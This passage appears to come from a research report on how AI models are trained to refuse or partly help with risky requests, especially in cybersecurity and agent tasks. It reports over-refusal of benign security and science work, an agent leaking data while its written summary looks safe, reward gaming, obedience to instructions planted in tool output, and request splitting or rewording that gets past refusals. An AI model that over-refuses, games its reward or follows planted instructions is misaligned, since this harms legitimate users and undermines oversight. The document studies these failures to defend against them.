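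In the controlled pair, however, the model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour than the one trained to refuse. OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably minor. Some loss of safety is plausible, because a one-line refusal contains nothing harmful, while an answer with explanations and alternatives leaves more room for mistakes.

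The newer models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, but the one trained with safe completions was about half a point more helpful.

All of these grades came from a model, and the safety grades relied on the same kind of policy that had guided training. A grader can share the blind spots of the reward. OpenAI therefore also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without showing them the policy:

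| | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence for the method itself, because the gains of 9 and 10 points come from comparing o3 with GPT-5 and may partly reflect GPT-5's greater general ability. The controlled results support the conclusion that safe completions give users more help at about the same level of safety, with some improvement on dual-use prompts.

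### When partial help beats both alternatives

The earlier threshold calculation allowed only two choices, helping or refusing. With partial help as a third, a developer can compare the average value of each response across everyone who sends the request:

value = (1 − p) × benefit to a legitimate user − p × harm through an attacker

Suppose 5% of the people who ask for a working exploit are malicious. An exploit is worth 1 unit to a legitimate user and lets an attacker do 50 units of additional harm. Describing the flaw and providing a fix instead gives 70% of the benefit and 10% of the harm.

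| Response | Benefit | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | 1 | 50 | −1.55 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description and repair | 0.7 | 5 | 0.42 |

Partial help is the best of the three options here because it removes much more of the harm than of the benefit. If it kept 70% of both, its value would be 70% of −1.55, or about −1.09, and refusing would be better. Partial help that cuts benefit and harm by the same share always has a value between those of refusal and full help, so it is never the best choice.

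Safe completions therefore work well when legitimate and malicious users need different things. An owner mainly wants the flaws fixed, so a repair gives him most of what he needs. An intruder needs a way in, so a repair is less useful to him, although it shows him where the flaw is.

### Rating a security request on five dimensions

Linder and colleagues developed a more detailed way to judge the content of cybersecurity requests. Experts rate each request's technical substance on five dimensions and ignore the user's stated purpose.

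| Dimension | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | None to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the model's response demonstrates | Non-expert to expert with over ten years' experience |
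| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common |

The first three dimensions estimate the harm from helping an attacker. Contribution and complexity show how much the response would raise the attacker's chance of success, and risk covers the damage if the attack works. A model that carries out most of an attack barely raises that chance if a beginner could have done the same work. Complexity also counts in favour of helping, since an expert-level answer lets defenders do work they couldn't do alone.

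Linder and colleagues use a codebase scan to show how the contribution grows as the user asks for more:

| Request | Contribution to an attack |
|---|---|
| Scan the code for syntax errors | None or almost none |
| Scan it for common security flaws | Minimal |
| Scan it and write an exploit for any flaw | Meaningful |
| Scan it, write the exploit, find targets and attack them | Full or near-full automation |

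They rate the security scan as minimal because an attacker would still have to turn a flaw into an attack. They also consider a similar scan, with proposed repairs, quite common among defenders. The other ratings presumably change as the request grows, because fewer legitimate users need an exploit and the possible harm is larger. But an exploit can still help defenders. A penetration tester, for example, may need a working one to convince a client that a flaw is real.

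The last version is easier to judge than the third. Owning the code doesn't give anyone the right to attack other people's systems, so an agent can refuse without knowing whether the owner or the intruder is asking. Whether it should help with the exploit alone depends on how much risk the developer accepts.

The framework leaves that decision open, and Linder and colleagues illustrate it with three policies. The strictest allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The policies differ on a request that has a meaningful contribution, medium risk, the complexity of an apprentice's work and a significant defensive benefit. The most permissive policy accepts it and the strictest refuses it. The middle policy accepts it if such requests are quite common among legitimate users and refuses it if they are quite uncommon. A developer can therefore see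 which rating changed the decision, which is difficult with a model trained on overall verdicts.

The ratings can also separate requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques treat the same. For example, one request asks how to run a script whenever someone logs into a Windows computer, and another asks how to load software whenever a particular network device starts. Both could help an attacker keep access to a system. The experts rated the Windows request as less risky, technically simpler and more common among legitimate users, since administrators often need programs to start automatically.

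### The limits of judging content

Content rules can restrict the people with the best reasons to ask. A fireworks professional probably already knows the standards that GPT-5 recommended and wants the numbers it withheld. A rule against details hinders legitimate experts most, because they usually need more than the overview that is most useful to beginners. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their strictest policy would block many useful defensive requests.

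*ALTSTEER*, a method from August 2026, does not change which requests a model refuses, but aims to make the refusals more useful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives. The model therefore doesn't start giving partial answers to requests it used to refuse, but it also keeps refusing the harmless requests it already refused.

Rating content also requires judgment. Linder and colleagues' experts disagreed about whether extracting data from a certain Windows file takes the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. The researchers describe their framework as structured expert judgment rather than objective measurement, and recommend combining several people's ratings. They don't yet have an automatic way to rate requests, which a developer would need because experts can't read every prompt.

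Raters sometimes disagree about which attack to imagine. The same list of flaws may be a small part of one attack but most of another. Linder and colleagues say that raters should score contribution at its highest value across all reasonable attacks. By that rule, the scan arguably deserves more than "minimal," since a way in might be all an intruder still needs. OpenAI's graders face a similar problem when they decide whether an answer meaningfully facilitates harm.

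Neither method solves request splitting, because a score for one response doesn't reflect what the user will combine it with. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, splitting requests worked on GPT-5 even though OpenAI had trained it on safe completions. Linder and colleagues recommend adding controls that check multiple prompts together.

### From answers to actions

A chatbot can make an answer safer by leaving out details, but an agent asked to delete a database, send an email or make a payment can only do it or not do it.

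OpenAI's 2025 reward has another weakness for agents, because it is based on only the prompt and the final response. An agent could copy customer records to an outside server and still earn full marks for safety by writing a summary that breaks no rule. The case in which GPT-5.2 redacted personal data only in its written answer is consistent with this weakness, although no experiment has shown that the reward caused it. Developers can score the agent's actions too. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes RUBAS, a method that scores whole trajectories for helpfulness and for the safety of the tool use, the tool inputs and the written response.

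Agents can still give partial help when a task has several steps, by doing some and leaving out others:

| Task | What the agent could do | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit flaws in a codebase | List the flaws and repair them | Write or run an exploit |
| Check whether a flaw is real | Test an isolated copy of the program | Test the live system |
| Send a questionable message to thousands of people | Draft a harmless version | Send the original |
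| Pay a suspicious invoice | Check the invoice and report the problems | Make the payment |

In the last row, the user gets something useful but not the payment. For a legitimate user who has already checked the invoice, this is little better than a refusal.

OpenAI applies a limit of this kind to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the public version won't build proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show that an attack on a flaw works. This hinders intruders who can't write their own exploits, but also penetration testers who have to prove a finding.

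Linder and colleagues suggest adding a dimension that separates assistance from execution. A company could then let an agent write a script but not run it. This rule reduces harm most when running the attack takes a lot of work, as in the GTG-1002 operation, where Claude worked for hours with little supervision. It helps much less when the last step is easy, such as sending a finished phishing email.

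An agent may not take a safe middle course even when one exists. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots in physically hazardous settings such as laboratories. When there was a safe way to complete the task, the models used it in 55% of the episodes where they made a single decision, but in only 29% of those where they controlled the robot step by step and saw the results of their actions. A model can miss the safe route by acting dangerously or by doing too little. GPT models declined 84% of the step-by-step episodes that had a safe alternative.

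These tests cover only ten tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it appeared in nine of them. The tests also concern accidents rather than malicious users. Still, the drop resembles the weakening of refusals when models get tools, and it suggests that a model's skill at finding safe alternatives in conversation may also carry over only partly to actions.

A developer who wants agents to give partial help also has to decide what counts as help. OpenAI's reward can give a high score to a clear explanation with good alternatives. That makes sense for a question, but it leaves an owner who asked for a repaired program without one. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, is stricter. If there was a safe way to finish an authorised task, it records an over-refusal when the agent doesn't finish and instead refuses, stops or offers something the user can't act on.

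### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has since extended its tests from answers to actions. In July 2026, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mainly measured whether the model produced output that the company's policies disallow. Two months later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "safe completion rate" that covers both the model's response and its actions. It also added separate tests for agents, based on difficult conversations from actual use. In some tests, the model has access to connected services it can act through. OpenAI found that Astra was better at recognising harm in such requests and at avoiding harmful actions.

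These tests can catch the agent that copies customer records and then writes a cautious summary. They don't show whether OpenAI also changed the reward used in training, and a model can improve on such tests for other reasons.

OpenAI now also uses the idea of meaningful facilitation in its tests of resistance to manipulation. Automated attackers talk to Astra over several turns and adjust their strategy to its answers, and graders score how far its responses could facilitate harm. Over n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every one, so the measure accounts for users who keep trying after a refusal.

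Meanwhile, OpenAI has returned to considering users' intent. Its tests for Astra include conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful purpose is clear only from the conversation as a whole. A separate safeguard can combine warning signs from several conversations. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

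With such a flag, the model can respond differently to two people who send the same words. If OpenAI had flagged the intruder for earlier activity, Astra might refuse his codebase scan but run the owner's. An intruder with a new account and no history would still get the same response as the owner.

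## Training agents to check actions before taking them

A reward based on the final response can miss harm done along the way, so developers can also train agents on the actions themselves. They give the agent whole trajectories to imitate, or base its reward on everything it did during a task, including refusing. *Before Retrieval Begins* found that training on written refusals carried over to tool calls in only some models, and it recommends directly supervising the decision to call a tool.

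### How ordinary agent training weakens refusal

Developers already train models on agent tasks, but mainly to make them better at completing those tasks. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* measured how this training affects refusal. The researchers fine-tuned five models, meaning that they trained finished models further on a narrower set of examples, in this case harmless web or coding tasks. They then gave the models harmful tasks of the same type.

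| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
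| GPT-4o mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but weaker refusal explains only part of the increase. On the web tasks, Qwen refused eight of 63 harmful tasks after training, up from two, yet it completed four times as many as before. It had become more competent, and its earlier incompetence had apparently prevented some of the harm. Llama and Gemini, however, refused so many fewer tasks after training that weaker refusal can't be dismissed as a cause.

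The fine-tuned models could still refuse. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot." Afterwards, the model was much more likely to open with words that start the task. When the researchers put "I can't" at the beginning of its responses, it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on benign ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. An automated search found better openings, which raised refusals of harmful web tasks by about 68 percentage points on average and barely affected benign tasks.

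Removing harmful actions from the training data may not be enough to prevent such side effects. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers generated synthetic agent data with a model instructed to act adversarially. Models trained on this data misbehaved even when the researchers had first filtered out the harmful actions. The experiment concerned agents' own misconduct rather than their obedience to malicious users, but it is a reason to test a model again after any training on agent tasks.

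### Pairing harmful tasks with harmless ones

A developer can counteract the erosion by including refusals in agent training. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 18,749 examples to do this. They started from 240 behaviour chains, abstract sequences of one to five actions that someone might use to cause harm, such as a web search followed by changes to files. A language model turned each chain into specific harmful requests to be carried out with simulated tools. It also used the same chains to write harmless requests, including borderline ones about security testing and medical research.

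Because the harmful and harmless requests are paired with the same tools, the model has to base its decision on what the user wants done. If only the harmful examples involved sending email, it could learn to refuse whenever it had an email tool. The harmless examples show a model working through the task with the tools, and the harmful ones show a refusal written by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on this data and tested them on AgentHarm:

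| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Refused benign tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Over-refusal rose in all three models, though by much less than correct refusal. The harmless examples limited the rise in over-refusal. When the researchers left them out, Qwen's score on benign tasks fell to about 35%. With an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, the trained Qwen refused 97.2% of harmful tasks, but also 29.0% of benign ones.

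These examples teach an agent whether to start a task, but none shows an agent discovering a problem partway through and changing course. *Beyond Task Completion* adds such cases for agents that operate a computer. Its training data has 2,199 trajectories of ordinary tasks and 81 refusals. In another 460 trajectories, the agent notices a hazard, such as a fake website, avoids it and finishes the job. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of this data and tested it on tasks that sound harmless but can cause harm when an agent carries them out.

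| Training examples | Harm avoided | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 5.0% | 41.8% |
| Ordinary tasks | 6.7% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 13.0% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 67.7% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 66.7% | 43.2% |
| All three kinds | 66.3% | 49.7% |

A small number of refusals produced most of the safety gain. Adding more didn't improve safety further, and it lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about five points. The "harm avoided" column is a crude measure because it also credits an agent that fails at the task. But the trained model still completed ordinary tasks, so it had not become useless. Further training for task success alone then raised completion to 54.2% and lowered harm avoidance by only two points, to 64.3%. Training an agent to finish tasks therefore doesn't have to reduce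 its safety much, at least if it has practised stopping first.

### Plan, check, then act or refuse

Imitation requires someone to supply a correct trajectory for every example. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method developed at Microsoft Research that instead lets the agent attempt each task several times and rewards the better attempts.

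At each step, the agent first writes a plan. It can then write a safety check, which considers possible harm, irreversible effects, changes to permissions and any risks in the latest tool result. Finally, it calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. Refusing is a tool call with a field for the reason. It ends the task, so the agent can't go on to make the harmful call, as some agents in earlier experiments did after declining in writing.

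The training tasks come from a set of about 2,000. Some are harmful, some are harmless, and some have both a safe and an unsafe way to finish. The agent attempts each task four times. A judge model, GPT-4o, then reads the attempts in pairs, including the reasoning and tool calls, and picks the safer and more appropriate one in each pair. Four attempts give six pairs. An attempt earns 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie:

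r_align(τᵢ) = Σ P(τᵢ, τⱼ), summed over the other three attempts

Here τᵢ is one attempt, and P is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on the judge's choice, so r_align lies between 0 and 3. The full reward also includes up to 2 points for correctly formatted output, minus a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens. The algorithm makes attempts more likely if they score above their group's average and less likely if they score below it. As in RLHF, the training signal comes from comparisons, but the judge compares everything the agent did in each attempt instead of two written answers.

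### An early and a late refusal

Suppose a user openly asks an agent to steal a company's customer records, and the agent refuses in all four of its attempts, but at different points. A judge that labels each attempt separately as appropriate or inappropriate might approve all four.

| Attempt | Label on its own | Comparisons won | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | Appropriate | 3 | +1.5 |
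| Lists the files, then refuses | Appropriate | 2 | +0.5 |
| Opens the records, then refuses | Appropriate | 1 | −0.5 |
| Copies the records, then refuses | Appropriate | 0 | −1.5 |

If all four attempts get the same label, none is above or below average, and the agent learns nothing from them. Comparing the attempts in pairs teaches it to refuse earlier. Scoring each attempt from 0 to 10 could do the same, but someone would have to define what each score means for thousands of different tasks, while a judge comparing pairs only has to decide which attempt is better.

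Comparison rewards an attempt for being better than the others, so if all four had stolen the records, the least damaging theft would still have scored above average. A single reward for the whole trajectory also doesn't identify which step was the mistake. *AgentBoundary* describes training a model to correct individual thoughts in an agent's reasoning, whether they are unsafe or needlessly cautious, with as few changes as possible, and to leave good thoughts alone.

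Agarwal and colleagues instruct the judge that an agent should refuse harmful tasks immediately, without attempting a safe version, and should never refuse harmless ones. In ambiguous cases, the judge is told to favour helping. The judge does not always follow these instructions. In one published group of attempts, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The judge gave 2.5 to the attempt that found and summarised a relevant file, but it ranked a refusal second, with 2.0, above two harmless answers from general knowledge. Training on this group would have made needless refusals more likely.

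### Results for four models

Agarwal and colleagues trained four open-weight models and tested them on AgentHarm, which they had not used in training. Its harmful and benign tasks come in matched pairs, so the two refusal rates also give an estimate of how well a model tells them apart. Signal detection theory measures this as

d′ = z(share of harmful tasks refused) − z(share of benign tasks refused)

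where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a d′ of zero. The last column applies this formula to the published rates.

| Model | Harm score | Refused harmful tasks | Refused benign tasks | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 2.2 → 2.0 |
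| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 1.7 → 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 2.5 → 2.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B improved most clearly. Before training, Phi-4 refused nearly half of the benign tasks. Training cut that rate by more than half, but the model also complied with more harmful tasks. Its d′ rose, so it became better at distinguishing harmful tasks from benign ones as well as more lenient. The other two models barely improved on harmful tasks and refused more benign ones.

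Qwen3-4B did improve on a separate set of benign tasks, where its completion rate rose from 44% to 85% and its turns became about four times shorter. It had probably been failing because it reasoned for too long, a problem that has little to do with safety.

These figures all come from one training run per model. When the researchers repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B six times with identical settings, refusal of harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94% and refusal of benign ones from 8% to 31%. One run had the highest refusal rate on both kinds of task, and another had the lowest on both. The six values of d′ ranged from 1.6 to 2.4, and five exceeded the untrained model's 1.8. The average gain is therefore probably real but modest, and differences of a few points in the table mean little.

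Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the agents obeyed instructions planted in a tool's output. Training reduced the share of these instructions that Qwen3-30B followed from 30% to 18%, Qwen2.5-7B from 40% to 33%, and Qwen3-4B from 46% to 43%. Phi-4's share rose from 28% to 39%.

In a privacy test, the share of trajectories in which Qwen2.5-7B leaked sensitive information fell from 32% to 26%, and the model became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38% to 32%, but it also became less helpful. Among its helpful responses, the share with a leak hardly changed (42% before and 41% after), so the overall drop came mostly from Phi-4 giving fewer helpful responses.

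Without the separate safety check, the trained Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks, fewer than before training. With labels for single attempts instead of comparisons between trajectories, it refused 79%. That is lower than the 87% it refused with comparisons, but well within the range of the six repeated runs, so comparing trajectories has not yet been shown to improve refusal. There is better evidence that it improves resistance to instructions planted in tool outputs.

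Much of the effect may come from giving the agent a way to refuse. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the safety check and the refusal tool without training the models. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5, and refusals of benign tasks rose from zero to 19% and 24%. The zeros seem to result from how the researchers counted refusals, since the agents had no refusal tool before, and GPT-4o refused nearly half of the plain requests in the Princeton rerun of AgentHarm. But the harm scores also fell, from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5.

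### Refusing in the middle of a task

Refusing an openly malicious task late is a mistake, because the request alone was reason enough to refuse. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) separated immediate from delayed refusals on AgentHarm and found that a small share of refusals came only after at least one tool call. The researchers suspect that a model may run a harmful search but refuse to post the result on social media. Delayed refusals made up a larger share when the researchers added long stretches of filler text, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The filler was random tokens, so ordinary tool results might have a different effect.

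A refusal rate counts both kinds the same, even if the agent sent 40 fraudulent messages before it stopped.

In other tasks, a good reason to refuse appears only when the agent is partway through. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to stop, therefore separates reasons to stop that exist before the agent starts from those that appear during the work. It also separates tasks that only produce information from those with irreversible effects. A late refusal does little harm if the agent has only gathered public information. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes an agent that looked up public background for a research project and saved some notes. It then refused to create a false identity and to email a suspicious link, and offered consent templates instead.

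An agent that refuses partway through a task can do less harm if it takes the reversible steps first and checks again before anything it can't undo. MOSAIC allows this but doesn't enforce it, because its safety check is optional. After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a safety check in 72% of its turns on AgentHarm, Phi-4 in 30.5% and Qwen3-4B in 0.1%. Qwen3-4B still addressed safety in its ordinary reasoning. A developer who wants a visible check before every payment or deletion has to require it in software, and even then the agent may write a sound check and act against it.

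### Evidence from the files and the judge's hindsight

Checking at every step helps most when the agent comes across new evidence during the task. During the codebase scan, the agent might find copyright notices that contradict the user's story, or a folder of customer records that the user then wants uploaded to an outside server. An agent trained only to judge the opening request would have no practice using such evidence.

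AgentHarm is a poor test of this skill because its harmful requests are openly malicious from the start. The privacy test is better, since the agent has to notice whose information it is handling.

The judge infers the user's intent from the same record the agent sees, so if the files contain no evidence of that intent, the judge can't distinguish the owner from the intruder either. If it follows its instruction to prefer helping in ambiguous cases, it will reward the agent for running the scan for either one.

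The judge's one advantage over the agent is that it sees how each attempt ended, but this could cause a problem. If one attempt at the scan turns up stolen customer records and another refuses at the first step for no good reason, the judge may prefer the refusal because it knows about the records. The agent would then learn to refuse a request that looked innocent when it arrived, and would refuse the owner too.

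## Verified users and evidence from outside the conversation

The developer can separately collect facts that are missing from the conversation and that better training can't supply. It can check who owns an account, watch what the account does over time and set its safeguards accordingly. Verified access means fewer restrictions for users whose identity or employer the developer has checked. If the codebase's owner has a verified account and the intruder doesn't, the agent can respond differently to the same request from each of them.

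The developer has to make these checks in advance. On June 12, 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, which replaced a single level in October 2026:

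| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
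| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team also needs evidence of its experience, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. The team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

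All three tiers still prohibit denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic's safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, also still apply. Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the customer to the uses described in the application and warns that Anthropic can narrow or revoke access.

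OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a similar programme in February. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some models. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and includes models specialised in cybersecurity. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The reduced refusals are off by default even after approval.

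Both companies restrict what a verified firm can do for its customers, whom nobody has vetted. Anthropic requires separate approval for this work. In one permitted arrangement, the firm's own staff operate Claude, and the customer receives the finished results without prompting the model.

OpenAI was at first more generous with access than Anthropic. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals, when only about 40 organisations had Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But now individuals with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards, while OpenAI's Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

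### What verification does to the odds

Verification is useful evidence because an attacker can't produce it as easily as a sentence about owning the code. Suppose again that 100 of the 100,000 people who send a security request are malicious, and that one of these attackers gets verified. The chance of malice in each group then depends on how many legitimate users get verified:

| Legitimate users verified | Chance of malice, verified users | Chance of malice, unverified users |
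|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.005% | 0.12% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 9.0% |

The first row has about 20,000 legitimate users and one verified attacker. Helping the whole group is therefore worthwhile unless that attacker does more than about 20,000 times the harm a refusal would do to one legitimate user. This lets a developer offer verified users riskier help, though doing so also increases the damage the attacker can do.

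As legitimate users get verified, malicious users make up a larger share of the unverified group. In the last row, the chance of malice exceeds the 2% threshold from the earlier example, so the agent should refuse everyone who is still unverified, including 999 legitimate users. These may be students, hobbyists or people without the right documents. A successful verification programme can therefore make things worse for honest people who can't join it.

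### One model in two forms

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model behind different classifiers, so they have the same learned refusal. If Anthropic trained that model to refuse all exploit development, it would refuse a verified penetration tester even with the classifiers relaxed. The model therefore has to assist with exploit development, and the classifiers have to block it for everyone else. Learned refusal is still useful for requests that no user should get help with, such as requests for working ransomware.

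The classifiers can't identify the intruder any better than the model can, because they read the same conversation. Anthropic can only make them more or less strict for a given account.

The classifiers consistently triggered in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as its fallback, Opus 4.8. Anthropic weighted the classifiers' training data towards long agentic tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

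OpenAI's programme may divide the work differently. The company attributes the reduced refusals to "more precise safeguards," which could mean changes to external classifiers, the model's instructions or its training.

### What an account's history adds

A developer that keeps records can also look at an account's requests together, which can reveal request splitting if the user hasn't spread the requests over several accounts. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, partly to detect attacks that operate across many requests.

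The developer can also compare a verified account's activity with the work the applicant described, which isn't possible for a new account with no stated purpose. If a team approved to analyse malware starts probing another company's network, a reviewer has reason to ask why, even if Claude would allow each step.

Some customers have good reasons not to share their data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because the retention policy would have covered its private questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention when they use the verification programme internally. This protects their confidential material but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if someone misuses the access.

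### Harmless work that classifiers block

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It designed Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two. The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones as what Anthropic calls a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

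In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. Outside evaluators encountered the safeguards more often. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch on about 8% of its tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused, but 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

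These figures are compatible because the tests contain much more science than ordinary sessions do. An average over all users does not show how much the margin affects a biologist or security engineer, for whom nearly every session may involve a sensitive subject.

Some of the blocks were plainly mistakes. In June, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports. The security specialist Matt Suiche complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that asking for secure code had the same effect. A classifier was responsible in both cases, since the switch happens when a classifier intervenes. Suiche suspected that the system reacted to keywords. Anthropic describes a probe and a second language model, which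 makes a simple word list unlikely, but classifiers can still react to a subject instead of a danger.

Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5.

### Refusals during and after an attack

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team tried to use commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

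The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The team used AI to finish an analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's first account did not name the models that refused. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) cites a later account in which the team found that Claude Opus and Fable largely refused. Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026) points out that Anthropic was the only provider Hugging Face named.

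It is unknown whether the models refused or classifiers blocked the requests. "Blocked by guardrails" sounds like a classifier, but people also use "guardrails" for refusals a model learned in training. Hugging Face used the models through APIs. When Fable's classifiers block an API request, the customer gets a refusal instead of an answer unless they have enabled the switch to Opus 4.8.

This was probably an error by Anthropic's own categories, which list incident response, log analysis and reverse engineering of malware as benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not intended to block. However, the team's messages were full of material from a real attack, so they may have sounded like one, as the student defenders' requests did.

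In *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) calls the time that defenders lose to such refusals a "safety penalty" that attackers don't face. His example is the Hugging Face case rather than a refusal that Talos experienced. He says that switching models delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't report how much time it lost.

A second first-hand account closely matches the codebase scan, though it involves no live attack. The developers of OpenWorker, an open-source project, asked agents to look for security problems in their own code. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both refused, although Codex mapped out possible attacks fairly well. The cause is again unknown. When a classifier blocks a request in Claude Code, the request normally passes to Opus 4.8, so the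 refusal came either from Fable itself or, after a block, from Opus 4.8 or its safeguards. Fable 5.1's classifiers are now supposed to allow such scans.

In a laboratory exercise at the security company ExtraHop, many models refused to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw. Most completed the investigation after the team reworded the request, while one major model refused every version. TechTarget's report doesn't specify whether the models or classifiers caused the refusals.

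### The argument for a wide margin

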